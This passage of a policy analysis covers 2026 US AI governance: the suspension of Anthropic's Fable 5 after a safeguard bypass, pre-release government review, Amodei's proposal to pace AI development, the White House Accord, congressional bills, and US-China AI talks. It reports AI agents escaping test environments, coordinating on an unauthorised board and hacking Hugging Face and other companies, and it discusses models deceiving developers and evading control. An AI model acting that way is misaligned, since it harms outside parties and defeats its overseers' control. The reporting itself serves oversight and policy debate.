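Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. When it repeated Amazon's tests, every model it tried could produce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, and the government has not published its side. But if Anthropic is right, the suspension only denied attackers something they could already get from a Chinese model. A stronger argument for the suspension would be that the bypass might have led to more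 dangerous ones, and officials could not rule this out in a few days.

Testing before release had not prevented the problem. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic had said at launch that it could not rule out narrower jailbreaks. It argued that no frontier developer could release a model if a narrow bypass were enough to have it withdrawn.

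Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests, and says it stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

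Besides a better filter, the government gained promises from Anthropic to give it expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign technical staff to work with its testers, and set aside computing power for its research. Some of these promises extended work Anthropic was already doing, but the June order could not have required any of them. Anthropic made them in the same post that announced the end of the suspension.

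### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and released the model to around 20 organisations on 26 June (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*).

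RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", but that complying was the best way to secure wider access. OpenAI assessed the model as below "critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. The government was therefore more cautious than the developer, perhaps because it knew something OpenAI did not or wanted to avoid another suspension after launch.

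GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, was the first model the company placed at the critical level. Its government review appears to have gone more smoothly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI had already slowed the release to add its own safety tests. It offered Astra first to a limited set of organisations, promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days, and kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

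Nobody outside the companies and the government knows which agencies tested Astra, what they found or whether they asked for changes. The new framework is dated 31 July, which left just enough time for a full review. A 30-day review that ended before 3 September must have started by 4 August, the day officials briefed the industry. Officials may have begun earlier, as they had with GPT-5.6. Because OpenAI was holding the model back anyway, the review may not have delayed it.

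### Whether a developer can refuse

The review is formally voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns that it will have gaps if major developers stay out. But critics on the left and right think developers can't realistically refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as a "de facto involuntary" system of approval, and cites Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof.

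The two cases support this only in part. Commerce forced Anthropic to act, but under export law, not the June order. OpenAI received a request, which it could legally have refused. But it had just seen the government take a competitor's best model off the market, and a similar directive would have cost it far more than a few weeks of limited sales. Lutnick also said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which implies that the model needed approval.

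Biden's order required companies to report but left them free to release their models. Trump's order requires nothing, yet within a month after he signed it, his administration had suspended one company's models and restricted the launch of another's.

### A licence without a law

Just Security argues that a mandatory licence would need authority from Congress, under either an existing statute or a new one, and that courts would quickly block a licence imposed without it. Trump's order does not invoke an existing statute. Defenders can reply that the framework is voluntary and that export law already gives Commerce power over what foreigners may receive.

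This reply may hold up in court but still leave companies with little protection. A developer would have to sue over an informal request, or over an export directive based on secret evidence, while losing sales every day. Anthropic did sue the Pentagon, but that dispute was over terms it refused to accept. With Fable 5, it could improve the filter and negotiate, which was quicker than suing.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that officials who can block a company's revenue could go on to demand concessions unrelated to security, much as Beijing decides what Chinese chatbots may say. Anthropic's experience gives mixed evidence for this fear. The company made several promises, but all concerned testing and security, and Commerce restored its models within three weeks even though the Pentagon was fighting the company in court.

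Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also calls for legislation, because a later president could undo executive measures as easily as the current one made them. Several bills in Congress would write pre-release testing into law.

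### Secret rules and large firms

More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass them, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. These risks don't justify hiding the deadlines, appeals or grounds for a refusal.

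Secrecy may be spreading to work that used to be public. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, according to *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, an article on the investment site Value The Markets. If so, outside researchers will find it harder to check claims like Anthropic's about Fable 5.

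The three companies that edited the draft also gain an advantage. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that only a handful of firms attended the briefing on the framework, and that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three. The review mainly burdens the largest developers, since most small ones have no model near the threshold. But a small developer would face a problem later if it approached the frontier without knowing the rules its competitors had helped to write.

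The exemption for open models helps some of these smaller developers, but it is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours. The administration may have decided that American rules on open models would achieve little while Chinese companies keep releasing theirs.

### What a cyber test can miss

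Testing for hacking skills can miss other dangers, because a model that is poor at finding vulnerabilities could still deceive its developers or pursue aims they never gave it. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift since Biden's order from AI safety, such as whether systems act on human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks.

Defenders of the review can answer that the two dangers overlap. An AI system trying to escape its developer's control would need to break into computers, so a test of hacking ability also measures part of what it could do if it tried. But such a test provides little evidence about whether the system would try. The test may also come too late, because the government encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. By then a developer may already have used the model for months to build its successor.

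In 2026 several AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of the environments meant to contain them. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, responded by calling for mandatory incident reports and "greater visibility into internal deployments". A review before release provides neither, but Biden's reporting rule would have come closer to doing so because it covered training runs in progress.

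### Why the administration accepted review

Trump could accept this policy partly because he did not have to call it regulation. Most of the June order concerns the government's own defences. It directs agencies to protect their networks and sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate the repair of vulnerabilities. As part of that plan, the review is meant to give defenders a head start.

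A security review before release does little to reduce the US lead over China, because it delays sales more than research. But RANE warns that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The Fable 5 directive went further than a release review, because it also cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The security agencies also gain from a review because it gives the NSA an early look at each new model, so they are more likely to support a review than a pause. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals".

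An informal process also leaves the president more freedom than a law would. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. Officials could stop Fable 5 over a single report and allow Astra's release despite capabilities its developer called critical, without having to explain why they treated the two models differently.

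This support for restraint has so far depended on a threat that security officials recognise. In September, when public concern had spread well beyond cyberattacks, Trump chose the White House Accord. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a move in the opposite direction, towards letting companies police themselves.

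## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier development and Washington's response

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that the leading AI companies slow down together, with the government's help. President Trump refused and offered the companies a voluntary agreement on safety controls instead. By early December members of Congress had drafted three major bills that would let officials stop a dangerous model. One would also let officials limit how fast models improve.

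### The incidents of summer 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI admitted responsibility. An agent using two of its models had escaped from a closed environment during a test for which OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation*, 2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

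The attacks occurred because the companies lost control of their own systems during testing, not because a foreign government or criminal was behind them. A review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent them. Members of Congress responded within days. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill on testing before deployment. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems.

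### What Amodei asked for

Supporters of a slowdown call it pacing, as in the title of a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei took up the phrase in a 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", where he argued that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally.

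Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. But Altman's promise did not commit OpenAI to slowing down. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but it needs its competitors' agreement to set a common pace and governments' help to bring in China.

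Amodei followed this on 30 November with a second essay, an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the main proposals:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any it considered unsafe.
- Evaluators inside the companies would have "employee-like access".
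- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

The waiting period limits speed most directly, but it would delay a company by less than its full length. The company could continue its research with the previous model while it waited, so it would lose only the extra speed that the new model provides. If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 90-day wait sets the company back by 15 days. If it doubles the speed, the setback is 45 days. A company with two new models a year would lose one month a year in the first case and three in the second. The delay would therefore grow as AI took over more of the research.

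At three months a year, a seven-month lead over China would last a little over two years if Chinese labs did not slow down at all. Amodei wrote that a full stop was "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He had already argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He accepts that losing the lead would be very dangerous, but he does not conclude that the United States has to go as fast as it can.

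Some critics think the proposal is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would do so. If superintelligence would be uncontrollable however carefully companies developed it, slowing down would only postpone the disaster. Amodei believes companies can build superintelligence safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

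### Why companies could not simply agree among themselves

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, researchers and investors to one that does not. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called this a "collective action problem" for the whole industry, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. In February, this pressure had already led Anthropic to limit its promise to pause alone to cases where it was well ahead.

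A joint agreement, the obvious solution, may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. When manufacturers agree to limit output, courts usually treat the agreement as a plain violation. A judge could see an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to train smaller models, or to release them later, in much the same way.

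A safety motive might not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 a society of professional engineers defended before the Supreme Court its ban on members bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could argue that their agreement concerned dangerous research, not prices, but they would be taking a large risk, since private plaintiffs in antitrust cases can win three times their losses.

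The Justice Department could reduce this risk by stating in a letter that it does not intend to sue over a particular plan, though the letter would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act goes further, giving companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. The administration may therefore have been able to permit a joint slowdown without new legislation, although it would have had to argue that slowing down served national defence.

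Companies don't need an antitrust waiver to ask for a law. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust suits since 1961, and competitors who all obey the same statute are not conspiring. A law would also bind a developer that refused to join an agreement. Probably the best reason to take the companies' requests for regulation seriously is that they could not arrange the same limits privately without risking an antitrust suit.

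There is also a reasonable argument against a waiver, which would let a few large companies decide together how fast their industry develops. They might use their meetings to divide up customers or keep newcomers out. A government that granted a waiver would need staff who could tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

### Trump's refusal

Trump rejected new safety rules almost at once. By 14 September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios. Later that month he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this position even with Xi Jinping's. David Sacks, who no longer worked for the White House, opposed an antitrust waiver, consistent with his warning in June that every month mattered in the rivalry with China.

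AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) attributes Trump's attitude to his view that the industry is critical to global competition and an engine of the American stock market. The stock market concern does not depend on China, so a president worried about share prices would still have a reason to refuse a slowdown even if Beijing agreed to slow its own developers.

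His refusal left the companies with few options beyond slowing down individually or accepting whatever form of coordination Trump was willing to offer. Anthropic slowed down on its own when it delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire external auditors and make a board committee responsible for compliance. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. SpaceX took part on behalf of Musk's AI business.

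| Clause | Date | What a company could do and still comply |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Give the team no power over training or release |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Hire one without completing an audit |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Announce the process before any control works |
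| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Set low standards |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Miss the date, since companies only "will aim" to meet it |

The clause on internal controls is the most relevant to the summer's incidents. The controls should monitor alignment and "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents had accessed systems in this way. If companies did this monitoring and prevention well, it could stop another such attack. But no clause in the table requires a company to hold back a model that fails the company's own checks, or limits how fast the company develops the next one.

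The Accord's design resembles the rules for company accounts. Listed companies in the United States must have internal controls over their financial reporting, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee. In July, as Lau and colleagues noted, the administration was reportedly considering an AI watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises stockbrokers. That body can fine or expel its members and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Accord includes auditors but no penalties. It also has no equivalent of the accounting standards that companies must follow, and experts still disagree about how to test whether an AI system is safe.

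Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and AP describes it as voluntary. A company that ignores it breaks no AI law, but the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, and a listed company can be sued for misleading investors about its controls. These laws apply to false statements, so a company could avoid liability by promising little or by admitting that it had missed a date.

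Under the Accord, an auditor who finds the same weakness at several companies learns something that no single company knows, and a board committee may ask questions that a chief executive would prefer to avoid. The signatories also now have a regular reason to meet officials together, but the Accord does not give them permission to agree on a slower pace.

### An intelligence chief in charge

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton chaired the SEC during Trump's first term, so he knows the kind of corporate supervision the Accord seems to draw on. As director, he coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which runs the classified tests of new models.

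The clearest change after two months is that the companies' promises now have dates. The Director of National Intelligence has no regulatory power over private companies, and a White House task force would need a statute to get any. Clayton can call executives to a meeting, share intelligence with those who have clearances and report to the president, but he cannot order Anthropic or OpenAI to stop a training run.

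His appointment may matter more for its effect on what the president hears. The case for a slowdown depends partly on whether China would secretly continue development, which the intelligence director is responsible for estimating. Putting him in charge of domestic AI safety as well could help if he has good evidence that Chinese labs are being cautious too. But it could also mean that every proposal to restrain an American company goes first to someone whose main job is to watch foreign rivals.

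In early December, the Force showed for the first time how it handles a technical warning. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade standards after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed discoveries about cryptography, the methods that keep data and payments secret. At the meeting on 3 December, the task force and the companies repeated the government's view that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible, because replacing cryptography takes years and has to begin before anyone can break it. But the difference in tone suggests the Force wants to reassure the public as well as manage risks.

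Some outsiders want the Force to examine the companies' internal work more closely. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, Brad Carson's group, had proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models. Officials would need this information to limit automated research, because otherwise they would not know how much of it companies were doing.

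### Two new bills with power to stop a model

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. A draft followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate the same week. Both bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do the same, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

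| | White House Accord | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models? | The company and an auditor it hires | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the company |
| When? | No fixed point | Before release | Before release or internal use |
| Who can stop a model? | Only the company | The regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
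| Can officials limit the pace of development? | No | Not directly | Yes |
| Do stricter state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MONITOR would require developers to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model, so any delay by the regulator would keep the model off the market. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. MONITOR would at least give the practice a basis in law, which Anthropic and others demanded after Commerce suspended Fable 5.

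Under the SAFE AI draft, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft's more important difference from MONITOR is that it would require testing before internal use, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that used an unreleased model. A licence to release would not have covered that test.

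Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against outsiders. If the final text makes liability strict, a company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation without having to show that the developer had been careless. That would give developers a reason to contain their agents even when no official was watching.

### Government testers or private ones

The two bills differ on who should do the testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the government has to do it at first, because a market in independent AI testing does not yet exist and will take time to develop. In its view, private firms could gradually take over, but only with official approval, and the government would always keep the power to step in. OpenAI's June proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, offers some support for this position by listing things only the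 federal government has, such as classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence.

Supporters of private verification can reply that a government office may struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models, and that an administration hostile to regulation could leave it short of staff. Private testers could compete for experts and would not change with every election. But a firm that wants repeat business has a reason not to upset the company paying it. To limit this conflict of interest, the July version of the FRONTIER Act required verifiers to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), though this works only if the verifier is willing to call the risk imminent.

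A government tester also answers to politicians. Under the SAFE AI draft, the Commerce Secretary could block a model, but he runs the department that promotes American exports. His successor might block a company's model for reasons unrelated to safety. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer promise "due process" as well as strong oversight. How well that protects companies will depend largely on whether they can appeal quickly to someone outside the department.

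### The power to limit growth

The SAFE AI draft goes further than any earlier bill in limiting the speed of AI development. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require them to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the two powers together would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

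Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities. A company knows how many chips it plans to use, and an inspector inside the company can check. Nobody knows before training exactly how capable a model will be, so a company could break a limit on capability growth by accident. Its model could also stay within the limit on the tests that CAISI used while improving much faster at other things. A rule about human oversight could also fail, because a person who approves hundreds of changes a day without reading them may satisfy it on paper.

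The race argument is also strongest against this form of restraint. If CAISI held American progress to half its present speed for a year and Chinese labs did not slow down, the United States would lose six months of its lead. Epoch AI puts the average lead at seven months, so one month would remain. A looser limit would reduce the lead by less, and a limit on automated research alone might reduce it very little at first.

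The draft allows CAISI to set such limits but does not require it to, so an administration that opposed them could leave the power unused. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill after 20 July 2027, the 18 months would end after Trump's term does, in January 2029, and his successor would decide whether to set the limits. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast, but it might make the bill easier for Trump to accept, since the limits on growth would not constrain him.

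### How the sponsors answer the race argument

Schiff speaks about China more directly than the SAFE AI sponsors do. He said in October that oversight should not weaken America's ability to compete with China, but also that competition is why voluntary promises fail, because companies that take care fall behind those that do not. His argument works well for American companies, since a law that binds all of them removes the advantage of taking less care. Such a law does not bind companies in China, however, and Schiff himself described the problem as global.

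The statements by Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) do not mention China. Jacobs instead presented uncontrolled models as a danger to national security, pointing out that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She was using a security argument against the people who usually make such arguments. Hers applies whether or not China is behind in AI, because an American model that attacks American companies does damage either way.

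That argument justifies testing and emergency powers better than it justifies limits on growth. A test or a halt applies to a particular model with a fault, and the developer can continue once it fixes the fault. A limit on growth slows every company, including careful ones, so a sponsor who wants one has to say how much of its lead over China the country should give up. None of the three did so in November. Beyer called the outline a step towards a safer future "for the country and the world", which suggests he hopes other countries will follow.

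Others in Congress promise both safety and speed. Lau and colleagues report that the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members from both parties, wants to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. Moran, one of its chairmen, has urged Republicans to offer voters safeguards that still let America move fast. This position is easy to hold for audits and incident reports, which take developers little time, but it leaves open what to do when a safeguard would slow them down.

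### Prospects in the new Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said in September that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). He thought the only realistic measure was his own, a kill switch that companies would control. But a company can use a kill switch only on an attack it knows about. The Hugging Face attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

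Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for agreement between the parties but predicts that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. SAFE AI has only one Republican sponsor so far and, like the FRONTIER Act, would have to survive a filibuster and probably a veto. Its supporters might do better to attach part of it to a bill Trump wants to sign, as opponents of chip sales did with the defence bill.

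Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against it to protect their authority. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer defeated a leadership challenger who had backed a joint committee. If several committees claim jurisdiction over AI, each can delay a bill that the others support.

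Disagreement over state law is another obstacle. None of the three main bills would preempt stricter state rules, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. But in March the White House asked for a federal rule that would preempt them, and AP reports that legislators still disagree about whether to do so. An obvious bargain would trade some preemption for stronger federal powers. Jacobs calls her bill "a floor – not a ceiling", but Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept narrow preemption with conditions.

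Public opinion favours the sponsors. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, expects more Republicans to break with Trump. Both are campaigners with reasons to sound hopeful. People who think AI is moving too fast may also disagree about which law to pass, and a modest bill on audits and incident reports has a much better chance of passing than limits on growth.

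### Sincere alarm or self-interest

The companies asking for restraint would also benefit from some forms of it. A slowdown that binds every company tends to preserve the existing ranking, which helps the leaders. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford compulsory audits more easily than a newcomer can. A company that has asked for regulation can also help write the rules.

The strongest evidence for this suspicion is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress and *Politico* published on 16 October, a month after Amodei's first essay. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have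 to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The bill would also let evaluators take payment from the companies they examined, and it would override some state laws.

Those thresholds are high. The attack on Hugging Face involved models that had evaded their developer's control, but it would probably not have met the test for damage or injury. By Anthropic's account, the flaw that led Commerce to suspend Fable 5 would not have qualified either, because weaker models could write the same code. The draft would therefore have protected Anthropic from another suspension like that one. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now, and that it read like business interests winning out over safety.

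Anthropic replied that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June. There is a reasonable case for a high threshold when officials have just taken a product off the market because of a single report. A company can believe both that AI is dangerous and that this administration would misuse a broad power to block it. But Anthropic was also warning that the industry was moving too fast for safety to keep up, and a bill that let the government act only when disaster was imminent would have done little about that.

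OpenAI had made a similar offer in June. Its blueprint proposed writing the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then overriding the states, an approach the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reports as "reverse federalism". OpenAI published it the day after Trump signed his order on pre-release review, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. The state laws require little that the company did not already do. But the blueprint also proposed a stronger CAISI that would measure how far AI systems were improving themselves, which a company interested only in light rules had no need to suggest.

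The case that the companies are sincere rests mainly on actions that put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic's six-week delay gave competitors time to catch up and came in the same month as its stock market listing, when investors were paying close attention. Outsiders cannot check how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed anyway to fix ordinary problems. Amodei has also put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, which is an odd thing to tell customers and shareholders if he does not believe it. Sceptics sometimes answer that such warnings advertise how powerful the product is. That may be true of vague talk about superintelligence, but it explains less convincingly why a developer would admit that its models had hacked three companies.

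Musk's support does not fit the protection theory neatly either. A company that is behind has less reason than a leader to freeze the ranking, unless it expects the slowdown to affect mainly the companies ahead of it. Endorsing an essay commits him to nothing, though, and his reply does not show that he would accept a binding limit.

The companies were most likely moved by both alarm and self-interest. Alarm explains why they asked for a common pace at all, while self-interest explains why their detailed proposals set high thresholds for government action and tried to override state laws. A legislator can therefore accept a company's warning without accepting its draft bill. Outside pressure can also change the draft. By 20 October, an angry reaction from safety advocates had led Anthropic to promise to revise its bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety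 backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Six weeks later, Amodei proposed limits on self-improvement that would apply well before any disaster was imminent.

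## The US–China talks on AI risk

A limit on American AI development would disadvantage the United States less if China accepted one too. The fourth premise of the race argument is that such a deal would be worthless because neither country could tell whether the other was keeping it. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI risk on and off since 2024, but they have never agreed to limit development, so nobody has tested this premise in practice.

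### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

Diplomats and security officials from the two countries held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The White House said the American side had raised China's misuse of AI, while Beijing said its delegation had protested against American restrictions. The Biden administration left office without holding a second round.

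Biden and Xi got further when they met in Lima that November. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment in almost the same words. They gave up little by agreeing, since neither military is known to want software to launch its missiles. The commitment is also very hard to check, because a president could give the order personally while relying on an AI system's faulty analysis of warning data, and outsiders couldn't tell.

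Trump revived the talks at his summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, where the two sides agreed to a new round on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials defended the talks, arguing that they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to reveal as little as possible.

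### The September agreement

American and Chinese trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, just before Xi's state visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set up an AI dialogue under the existing trade talks and held its first session during the meetings, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The dialogue's leaders therefore have direct access to the two presidents. But they also negotiate over tariffs and farm exports, so either side can hold up progress on AI to win concessions on other issues.

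In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Trump administration announced a dialogue with China to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets this text beside the nearly identical one from China's State Council. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while the State Council said "in" November. The White House also claimed that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

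Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has explained what counts as an incident or what it would tell the other. The attack on Hugging Face in July suggests why this matters. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have noticed first and suspected American state hackers. A call to Washington would have helped only if OpenAI had already told American officials what it knew, and no federal law requires developers to report such incidents.

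The most detailed proposals for filling these gaps came from the Chinese side. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an outlet linked to Chinese state television, cited a person involved in the negotiations and listed questions for the November round, such as which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly each side must report it, and what happens if one side fails to. It also quoted Jerry McNerney, the California state senator behind SB 813, who thought his state could test cooperation with China before Washington did. The American government had not published an agenda, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Bessent had suggested some overlapping topics, including uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to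 non-state groups.

A duty to report accidents by set deadlines would be a real commitment, but it would not limit development. Companies could keep training more capable models as long as their governments reported the accidents.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

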